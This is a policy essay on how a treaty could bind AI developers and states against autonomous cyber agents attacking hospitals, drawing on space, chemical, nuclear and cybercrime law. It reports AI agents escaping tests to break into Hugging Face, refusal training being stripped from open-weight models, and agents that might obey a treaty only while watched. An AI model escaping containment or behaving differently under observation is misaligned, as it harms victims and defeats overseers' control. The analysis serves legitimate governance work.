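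Canada relied on both texts after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory in January 1978. Canadian agencies spent almost C$14 million finding and removing the debris, some of it lethally radioactive, according to the documents in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. *After the Fall*, a study of the claim, notes that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

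The Cosmos 954 case is good evidence that one state will pay another for an accident under rules of this kind, but it did not test Article VI, because the satellite belonged to the Soviet state. The facts were also unusually easy to prove. Moscow had reported the launch to the United Nations, Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs, and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. There is no comparable launch record for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network from rented computers.

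A treaty that copied Article VII literally would make both B and C liable to D in the opening case, because B launched the agent and C provided the territory. Article VII does not list the country where an object was built, so state A would not be liable unless the agent ran on the developer's own servers there. The Liability Convention also lets a victim recover all its damages from any one of the launching states, so C might have to pay in full for an attack it knew nothing about and then try to get the money back from B. Countries with many data centres would therefore have little reason to sign such a treaty.

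Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty works partly because a government would almost certainly know if a company were launching a rocket. If states had to answer in the same way for every AI agent run from their territory, they would be responsible for ransomware gangs they didn't know existed. A more plausible rule would make a state answer only for developers whose models exceed a capability threshold, including when those developers run the models in tests. Few companies would qualify, and the state would already know who they were.

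### A ban on states that national law extends to companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for the combined rule. Article I forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. Article VII, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do. Each state must pass criminal laws for this purpose and apply them to its nationals abroad.

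The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote the prohibition once, for states, and used Article VII to extend it to everyone else through national law. *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, goes through Article I line by line and lists what national law must forbid. Drafters of a cyber red line could take the same approach. If the red line barred states from attacking hospitals with autonomous agents, each state would have to make it a crime for a company or a gang to do so.

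National laws of this kind do reach individuals. American prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car and letterbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. A cyber statute would need a threshold of seriousness for the same reason, so that it would not treat a personal dispute involving a hacking agent as an international matter.

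The broad definition that caused trouble in Bond's case also covers chemicals that are not on the Convention's lists. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with one of these, the frog toxin epibatidine. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explained that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people counts as using a chemical weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed. The lists help determine which factories must report to the OPCW and receive inspectors. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics. Companies may make it, but states must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year.

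This separation could solve a problem with capability thresholds. A high threshold would probably have missed the model behind the 2025 espionage campaign. A red line could instead ban the attack regardless of which model carried it out, and use the threshold only to choose which developers to inspect. A badly set threshold would then weaken the inspections without making the attack legal.

The chemical regime also covers governments' own laboratories. States may keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research on protection, and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain declared its chemical defence programme to the OPCW in April 2025. This is a useful model for bodies like AISI, whose test agents attacked real targets, because it lets governments do dangerous defensive work as long as they report it to an outside body.

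Inspectors check these reports on site. In 2025 they made 200 visits to industrial facilities in 39 states, according to the OPCW. The organisation plans 210 for 2026 but has warned that rising travel costs and poor security may prevent it from completing them all. The industry has thousands of plants, so the programme depends heavily on states to supervise their own companies, and many states lack the laws to do so. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 of the Convention's 193 members had passed all the basic legislation, 36 had passed some of it, and 26 had passed none or had not reported any.

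A red line on AI developers would probably start with similar gaps. These would matter less at first, because only a few countries have companies that can train the strongest models, but they would matter more once capable open-weight models were in use everywhere.

Syria shows that a state can join a treaty and still cheat. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the OPCW found the declaration inaccurate and incomplete. Four OPCW investigations have since concluded that the Syrian armed forces used chemical weapons. The government fell in December 2024 and its successors began to cooperate, but 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in the declaration remained open. In January 2026 a team went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had reportedly been taken to a scrapyard a month earlier. Inspectors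 needed more than a decade to get this far, and a cyber command could hide a copy of an AI model much more easily than metal cylinders or chemical residues.

The OPCW's secretariat has a standing mandate to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks, but only for attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, member states must decide case by case whether it may do so. The secretariat has confirmed a riot control agent in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, but it has no mandate to name whoever used it. Negotiators of a cyber red line should decide in advance who may investigate an attack, because after one happens the accused state will have a say in that decision.

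### Sponsors that must take care and operators that must pay

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can explore or mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority gives it a contract. Article 139 makes the sponsor responsible for ensuring that the company obeys the rules. But a sponsor that took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance is not liable for damage the company causes.

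In 2010 the Authority asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to explain what this means. Nauru, a Pacific island state that had sponsored a mining company, had raised the question because it feared it could not afford the damages. In February 2011 the judges advised that a sponsor must do its best to make the company comply but does not have to guarantee the result. It has to pass and enforce laws, and a contract with the company is not enough. The required care increases with the risk and may become stricter as scientific knowledge improves. The sponsor is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure causes the damage.

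This gives a government a strong reason to legislate, because good laws, properly enforced, protect it from liability. In the opening case, A could escape liability to D by showing that it had required the developer to test its model, keep logs and report incidents, and had checked that the developer did so. States would accept this rule much more readily than one like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The rule would also avoid the argument over whether a general duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace, since the parties would have agreed to the duty in writing.

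The hospital might do worse, because nobody would compensate it if A had been careful and the developer could not pay. The judges recognised the same gap in the rules for seabed mining and suggested a trust fund to fill it.

They also advised that rich and poor sponsoring states have broadly the same duties, because companies would otherwise look for the most lenient government. But a company can also turn to a government outside the treaty. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga had sponsored, applied to the United States, which has never joined the Convention, for permission to mine the Pacific seabed outside the Authority's system. An AI treaty on this model would depend even more on American membership, because so many of the leading developers are already in the United States.

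The nuclear liability conventions make companies liable for accidents. Under the 1960 Paris Convention and the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if the operator was not careless, and almost nobody else can be held liable. This principle, known as channelling, protects the firms that designed and supplied the reactor and makes it clear whom victims can sue. The operator must carry insurance, usually up to a fixed limit, and under the Vienna Convention the state where the plant stands must cover any shortfall below that limit.

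Japan had joined neither convention when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, but its own law also made the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, solely liable for compensation, with no cap. In 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a claim against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. The compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, far more than the operator could pay by itself, so the government set up a fund to keep the company solvent.

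For AI, it is harder to decide who the operator is. A developer that only supplies a model resembles General Electric, so copying the nuclear rule would exempt it and leave the hospital to sue whoever deployed the agent. A developer resembles Tokyo Electric Power more closely if it runs the model on its own servers or is testing the model itself, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A treaty could channel liability to the developer in those cases. If an unknown gang used an open-weight model, no one could be held liable as the operator.

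Compulsory insurance could still be useful, because an insurer would probably want to see how a company isolates its tests before covering them. But the conventions are about accidents and would not help against B's cyber command. They exempt the operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, and a 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention excludes plants used for military purposes.

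### Contractors and vendors of hacking tools

The *Montreux Document* of 2008, on private military companies, is the only one of these texts to divide duties by each state's relationship with a company. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work on it, according to an analysis of cyber proxies by the London think tank Chatham House. The document is not binding. It restates states' existing obligations under humanitarian and human rights law and adds recommended practices.

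The contracting state, which hires the company, should choose its contractors carefully and write legal standards into their contracts. The territorial state, where the company works, should decide which services it will allow there. The home state, where the company is registered or headquartered, should control what the company may sell abroad. Switzerland put this home-state duty into law in 2013. Swiss security companies must notify the government before they work abroad, and they may not take a direct part in hostilities.

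These categories fit private cyber operations well. If state B hires a company from state A to run an agent on computers in state C, B is the contracting state, A the home state and C the territorial state. Under the American programme for private firms, the United States would be both the contracting and the home state, and the country with the gang's server would be the territorial state. A territorial state can usually see armed guards and refuse them visas, but it may learn of a remote operation only when a server stops working, if at all. A cyber version would therefore need to require the contracting state to notify the territorial state, which would often defeat the operation's purpose.

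A United Nations working group has drafted a binding convention on such companies that would expressly cover services in cyberspace. Chatham House thinks states are still some way from agreeing on it, and that Russia might not join even if they do.

The Pall Mall Process is more relevant to AI agents. Britain and France started it in February 2024 to restrain the trade in commercial intrusion tools, such as the spyware that governments buy to break into phones. In April 2025, more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states. Under the code, governments should regulate the companies that sell these tools and control how their own agencies buy and use them. Chatham House describes the adoption and enforcement of this and similar initiatives as uneven.

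The code is modest, but it shows that some governments will accept commitments as both regulators and customers in a single text, as the combined rule would require. Most of these governments already agreed with one another, and Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, did not join the 2024 declaration. How far the process applies to general-purpose models is also unclear. A company that sells an agent specifically for breaking into networks would fall within its aims, but a developer whose general-purpose model can also break into networks would have a good argument that it sells something else.

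### Companies under the cybercrime treaties

Two treaties already require states to hold companies liable for hacking. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001, has been in force since 2004 and had about 80 parties by 2025. Under Article 12, states must hold a company liable if one of its leaders commits a cybercrime for its benefit, or if poor supervision by its leaders allowed someone under its authority to do so. Each state may choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties. Article 18 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime has a similar rule for companies that participate in the crimes the convention defines.

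If a director told an AI agent to steal a competitor's files, these rules would clearly apply. But both treaties define hacking as intentional, and under Article 12 a human being must commit the offence. No one at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face, so the poor supervision that came to light afterwards would probably not have made the company liable under either treaty. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would close this gap nationally. An amendment or protocol could close it internationally by extending the rule on poor supervision to a company's AI agents and dropping the requirement for a human offender.

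Neither treaty does much to restrain a state's cyber command. The Budapest Convention covers access to computers "without right", and its explanatory report states that this does not affect lawful government activity. If B's law authorised the attack on the hospital, B would see no crime to investigate.

The United Nations treaty is also some way from taking effect. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to the UN's crime agency, UNODC. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* counted 75 signatories in the spring of 2026. The treaty needs 40 ratifications, and Vietnam's, on 17 April, was only the third, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for U.N. Convention against Cybercrime*.

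### What outsiders can see and count

Most of these regimes regulate whoever operates or uses a dangerous thing and largely leave out its maker. Space law does not make a country liable for building a satellite that another launches, the nuclear conventions protect reactor suppliers from liability, and the *Montreux Document* covers private military and security companies but not the manufacturers of their weapons. The exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates manufacturers by finding and measuring what they make. Each regime depends on something that outsiders can observe, and autonomous cyber agents often have no good equivalent.

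| Regime | What outsiders can observe | Nearest equivalent for autonomous cyber agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Launches and registered objects | None for most agents; a state could register the largest developers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plants, stocks and chemical traces | Data centres and training runs, but not copies of a model |
| Seabed mining | Ships, and contracts with the Authority | A developer's licence, if its state requires one |
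| Nuclear liability | A plant at a known address with an insured operator | The company that runs a closed model |
| *Montreux Document* | Contractors on a state's territory | A contract, which may be secret |
| Cybercrime treaties | Human suspects and the company they work for | The same, if a person ordered the attack |
| Pall Mall Process | Vendors and, sometimes, their customers | Developers and their customer records |

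In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to help enforce global red lines, including one on weaponised AI. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Industry would set standards for manageable risks, but Chesterman does not trust companies to uphold outright prohibitions voluntarily. States would still do most of the regulating.

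The political part of this comparison is persuasive. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for access to civilian technology, and a country with no leading AI company might similarly accept limits in return for access to strong defensive models. In 2021 Chesterman judged that weaponised AI was beyond most countries but expected them to catch up before long, at least in weapon systems. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, which supports his prediction.

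IAEA inspections are harder to replicate for AI. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium they find there. A shortfall of 8 kilograms of plutonium raises an alarm because they treat that amount as enough for a bomb. Copying a model leaves the original on the developer's servers, so a similar count would not detect the copy. An AI agency could count the large data centres that developers need to train the strongest models, which would help it supervise them. This would help much less with deployers, because running a finished agent takes far less computing power, as the low cost of AISI's Zero Energy runs suggests.

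The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats states unequally. It requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, while the five it recognises as nuclear powers accept some voluntarily. The United States and China might want a similar exemption for their cyber commands. If they got one, the agency would inspect everyone except the states best able to cross the red line. Chesterman also acknowledges that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any country.

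*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, suggests a different approach for states' own agents, which would obey their governments except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Other parties to the treaty could test the agents before accepting them. The article considers a liability regime modelled on space law but argues that it would probably take too long to negotiate. It favours interpreting the existing law of state responsibility so that an agent's acts count as those of the state deploying it.

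Under this plan, nobody would have to count copies, and others would have some way to test a state's promise about its cyber command. The article acknowledges the difficulties. It proposes the plan for future agents because current ones are too unreliable, and an agent might obey the treaty only while it knew somebody was watching. If a power grid protected by the treaty were attacked, the victim might still be unable to tell whether an AI agent was involved or which state had sent it. A state could also show its rivals an obedient agent and attack with a different one.

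## What each design would reach and whether it could be enforced

The hospital in state D could lose its records in at least five ways. A developer's model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach. Hackers working for state B could open accounts on a model that a foreign company hosts. B could also use a model under a contract with its developer, download an open-weight model, or train one in its own laboratory. The three designs cover different routes, and on some routes nobody outside B is likely to discover a breach.

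| Route to harm | Developer-only rule | States-only rule | Combined rule | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a developer's tests | Covered, if duties start before release | Not covered | Covered | The developer's logs, or the victim's monitoring |
| State hackers misuse a hosted model | Covers the developer's safeguards, but not the hackers | Covered, if the hackers' acts are attributable to the state | Covers both | The developer's account records, with intelligence on who held the accounts |
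| State uses a model under contract | Covers the developer's testing and security, but probably not the use | Covered | Covers both | Contract records, leaks, traces on the victim's network |
| State runs an open-weight model | Covers the release, if the model was above the bar, but not the use | Covers the use | Covers both | Public tests of the model for the release; for the use, traces on the victim's network and perhaps a cloud company's records |
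| State builds its own model | Not covered, unless state bodies count as developers | Covers the use | Covers the use, and the training if state bodies count as developers | Leaks, or traces on the victim's network |

The combined rule covers every row because it adds the other two rules together, but it is weaker than that coverage suggests because enforcing it requires evidence. A regulator can demand a company's records when the model runs on the company's servers, but only B has full records of what the agent did if B downloaded or built the model.

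### A state with a downloaded model

Suppose the leading company in state A trains a model above the capability bar and, as A's law requires, supplies it only to vetted customers. About six months later, a company in state E publishes the parameters of a model that is nearly as good. State B's cyber command downloads a copy.

The company in E can no longer influence what happens. Anyone who has the parameters can often easily undo the company's training of the model to refuse harmful requests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers simply tried again. Cost is no obstacle for a state. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. The same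 run cost about $85 with the American models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

B's agent then needs a way into the hospital, and a browser flaw could provide one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. If B's agent did the same, it would only need one hospital employee to click on a malicious link.

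D would have to show that an AI agent carried out the attack without a human approving each step, and that B sent it. Proving the agent's autonomy may be as hard as proving that B was responsible. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack resulted from new AI capabilities or conventional methods. D is unlikely to do better. B could admit to the intrusion and claim that its officers approved every step, which would put the attack outside a red line on autonomous agents. Drafters could require the accused state to produce its approval records, but B could forge them. It would be safer to forbid attacks on hospitals by any means and treat the use of an autonomous agent as an aggravating factor.

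Under the developer-only rule, B has not breached the rule, but E may have failed to regulate its company if E is a party and the model was above the threshold. D could prove much of this easily because the release was public and anyone can download and test the model, but winning the case would not remove the copies already downloaded. Under the states-only rule, B is in breach, but it holds most of the evidence. The combined rule would let D bring the easier claim against E while gathering evidence against B.

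### Why developers are easier to bind

Very few organisations can train the strongest models. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of them, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. A regulator can inspect a dozen companies, but not every gang that might misuse their models. Developers can also act earliest. The company in A can test its model before anyone attacks, whereas the victim in B learns of the danger when its records disappear.

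Chan wants the United States and China to agree on common restrictions for models, including on cyber uses. Without them, he expects "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. This is a good reason for an international rule, because strict American law would achieve little if attackers could use an equally capable Chinese model instead.

Testers can measure what a model can do, though less exactly than a treaty might assume. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding at almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The suite could therefore no longer measure the upper limit of their abilities. AISI warned against treating any single benchmark result as precise.

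The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. With a limit of two million tokens, the small units of text that models process, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take them 10.5 hours. A company that wanted to stay below the bar would choose the smaller limit. A treaty would therefore have to cover the testing conditions as well as the score, and leave both to a technical body that could revise them every few months.

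### How much time a duty on closed developers buys

A rule that bound only the developers of closed models would hold until an open-weight model caught up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag on cyber tasks seems somewhat longer. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.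 Lyptus independently estimated the lag at about 5.7 months.

The newest figure is from 16 October, when Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. This does not prove that the lag is growing, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

All these estimates are uncertain. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models can do, so the gap may be smaller than it estimated. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also depends on the skill. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly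 as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws.

A reasonable working estimate of the lag is therefore about half a year, and longer for the hardest skills. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match Astra between early January and early April 2027, which fits Haigh's expectation that this will happen during 2027. But AISI cautions that its July result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

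AISI calls the interval "preparation time" for defenders. In six months a software company can fix many of the flaws a new model finds, but a hospital that has to replace old scanners and retrain staff will probably need longer.

Withholding closed models might lengthen the lag. CNAS accuses Chinese developers of gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their abilities. Those developers would have less to copy if only a few customers could use the strongest models, though nobody has measured how much difference this would make. Extending the duty to open-weight developers would lengthen the lag further, but China would have to enforce it. Z.ai has shown that some restraint is possible by initially limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments.

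### Why states still need a rule of their own

A promise by states would still apply after open models caught up with closed ones. It would bind B whether its cyber command had bought, downloaded or built its model. It would also bind the party that picks the target. The company in A did not choose the hospital, and the developer laws now in force largely exempt the military and national security bodies that make such choices.

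The main difficulty is checking compliance. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because the monitoring that would prove a state's compliance could also expose its secrets. To show that none of its agents was aimed at D's hospitals, B might have to let inspectors see its target lists. In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings says that computers lack the large physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to control. He compares AI with biology, where states have struggled to devise a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

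Past promises are not very reassuring. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. CNAS cites that deal as an example of Beijing's poor record of compliance, though it still favours talks on military AI. B could also give an agent to a group of hackers and deny controlling them. Chan warns that a private group could make its attack seem to come from another country. D might then accuse a government that had kept its promise.

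A states-only rule also does nothing about private accidents, which make up much of the public record.

An unverifiable promise can still have some effect. A lawyer inside B's cyber command could cite it to stop an operation, and if an operation went ahead and leaked, D could point to a definite breach without arguing about sovereignty. Dubber and Lazar are right to worry that a ban could make defenders complacent, but a hospital should keep offline backups whatever governments have promised.

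### Whether a developer can refuse its own government

A developer-only rule would restrain states indirectly if companies could refuse to supply them. The best test so far is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government cited national security in rejecting any restrictions, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A company that refused to help with a cyberattack could expect similar treatment.

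The Pentagon invoked a rarely used supply-chain law against Anthropic, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted, although the government could have ended its contract with the company in the ordinary way. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

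The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts, and it won in California. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation". The court permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation.

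Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two statutes define the risk differently. The one in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided that this person need not be hostile, but the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

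The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's objection that an operation the military was considering would breach its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

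The court also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. This matters for any red line that limits a model's behaviour, because developers implement such limits through training. On this reasoning, the government might designate an American company a supply-chain risk for training its model never to attack a hospital. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

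Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) said in mid-November that such requests rarely succeed but this one might have a better chance, given the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. Until the court changes its decision, the Pentagon can tell contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it.

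So a developer can refuse its own government, but the consequences for it are severe and the refusal may achieve little. OpenAI took a military contract within hours of the designation, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model while the dispute continued. Refusal would be more effective if the law required every developer to refuse, because the government could not turn to a more willing competitor. Congress would have to pass that law, probably against the president's wishes.

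### Countries with no leading developer

Most governments have no company that could build a model above a high capability threshold. A rule that bound only developers would require little of them, but they would depend on the United States and China to enforce it. It would give them some protection from criminals and from accidents in American laboratories, but none from the American or Chinese cyber command.

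These countries also have little say over who receives the strongest models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The British AISI had access, and Anthropic later offered the European Union access too. Most other governments and central banks had none. Chatham House warns that they could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity.

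Chatham House sees two options for such countries. One is to align with the United States or China and offer data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, though this would not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. The other, which it prefers, is to share information, build joint response teams and negotiate with the companies as a bloc. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that countries could also gain influence by allowing AI agents into their markets only if the agents meet agreed standards. A large market such as the European Union could probably do this, but a developer might leave a small country instead of meeting its standards.

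A rule on state conduct would give these countries more, because the great powers would owe the duty to them directly. But some of them would also have to give something up, and a smaller power that regards an autonomous cyber agent as its substitute for nuclear weapons will hesitate to sign.

State C has no developer, but it hosts the rented computers, so it would have to investigate complaints and cut off attackers. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue as Chan, notes that many developing countries lack the capacity to regulate and enforce. He also warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap and make it harder for poorer economies to enter the industry. Richer parties would probably have to pay for training and technical help if they wanted C to carry out these duties.

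### What defenders would lose

A bar on capability would also restrict defenders, because the ability to find a flaw helps in both repairing and exploiting it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models it had tried first.

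Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch's Firefox result supports Papadatos's point about speed, since users can't install a fix until it reaches them.

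The usual reply is to withhold the strongest tools from the public but give them to vetted defenders. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI offered "trusted access" to verified security workers. This answers much of the objection for large banks and software companies. It works less well for an ordinary hospital, which may never have applied and can't wait for approval while an intruder deletes its records. Regulators could reduce the problem by pre-approving national response teams and the security firms that serve hospitals.

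Vetted access also does not replace the privacy of open-weight models. As AISI notes, an organisation can run one without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital with confidential records. Once an open model matches a restricted one, attackers can get the ability anyway, so the restriction mainly hampers defenders who follow the rules. The capability threshold for restricting models should therefore rise as open models improve. A rule on state conduct avoids these problems because states can promise not to attack hospitals without limiting the tools that defenders can use.

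### What a combined rule would have to contain

A combined rule would need at least five clauses, which might read as follows:

1. Each state shall ensure that no autonomous cyber agent under its control attacks hospitals, power or water systems, or nuclear command systems, and shall not supply such an agent to anyone for that purpose.
2. Each state shall require developers under its jurisdiction, including its own laboratories, to test, contain and monitor models above the capability bar, starting with their first internal use.
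3. No contract, security classification or national exemption shall release a state or a developer from these duties.
4. A state that learns of a serious intrusion by an AI agent from its jurisdiction shall notify the affected state within 72 hours.
5. The acts of an agent are the acts of the state that deploys it, even if the agent exceeds its instructions.

The ban on supplying agents avoids the argument over effective control. If B gave a group of hackers an agent to attack the hospital with, B would be in breach for supplying it, and D would not have to prove that B directed the attack. The list of targets is short because states are more likely to accept a narrow rule. The rule would still allow a cyber command to use agents for ordinary espionage or against an enemy's air defences.

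The second clause would require a developer to contain its model during tests, when several of the recent accidents happened. It would also apply before a company published an open-weight model, after which the company's duties can have little effect. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web, so the United States would have to extend its current policy.

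The clause on contracts responds to the Anthropic dispute and to the Californian law, which gives way to conflicting federal contracts. A government could still buy a powerful model, but the contract could not exempt it from monitoring, and inspectors with security clearance would have to see classified contracts. The text should also forbid governments from punishing a developer that refuses to help with a prohibited attack. Without that protection, a company in Anthropic's position would have to choose between complying with the treaty and keeping its largest customers.

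After an incident, the developer would tell its own government, which would pass the warning on. Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier under this rule. Companies would comply readily enough if the deadline were clear, but a cyber command would find the duty much harder to accept, because admitting that its agent had entered a hospital's systems by mistake would reveal the operation. Negotiators might encourage reporting by treating prompt notice and help with repairs as grounds for a milder response.

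CNAS has asked what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. Under the fifth clause, the deploying state would be responsible for the attack. An early warning could persuade the victim that the attack was an accident and so prevent retaliation, but the state would still have to stop the agent and repair the damage. The equivalent rule for companies belongs in national law, which should hold developers responsible for what their own agents do in tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

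### Objections to combining the duties

Binding everyone could make it easier for each party to shift blame. After the attack on the hospital, B might blame a defect in the model, the developer might blame B's instructions, and A might insist that it had regulated the developer properly. To prevent this, the treaty would have to treat B's attack and A's failure to regulate as separate breaches, so that proof of one would not excuse the other. D could claim against both states but could not recover the same loss twice. Some disputes over evidence would remain, since one log file may contain signs of both a faulty model and a reckless order.

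Combining the clauses could also make agreement harder. Governments willing to regulate companies might refuse to sign because the same text restricted their own cyber commands. Negotiators could put state conduct in a separate protocol so that the rest could go ahead, but the great powers might then sign only the part about companies. That would leave the same gap for governments as a developer-only rule.

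Delay is another problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after states signed it, while open-weight models catch up with the leading models in months. Any model that alarmed the negotiators would probably have a freely available equivalent before the treaty took effect. This is a serious objection to a treaty that sets a fixed capability threshold, but less so to one with a threshold that a technical body can adjust, and hardly at all to the limit on what states may attack.

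The hardest condition to meet is the consent of the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and two of the strongest cyber commands. Neither has publicly offered to accept limits on cyberattacks of this kind. Other countries could go ahead without them, restraining their own forces, regulating the data centres they host, and setting conditions for selling models in their markets. But the treaty would not oblige the United States or China to restrain their cyber commands, or to regulate what their companies did at home before a model went on sale.
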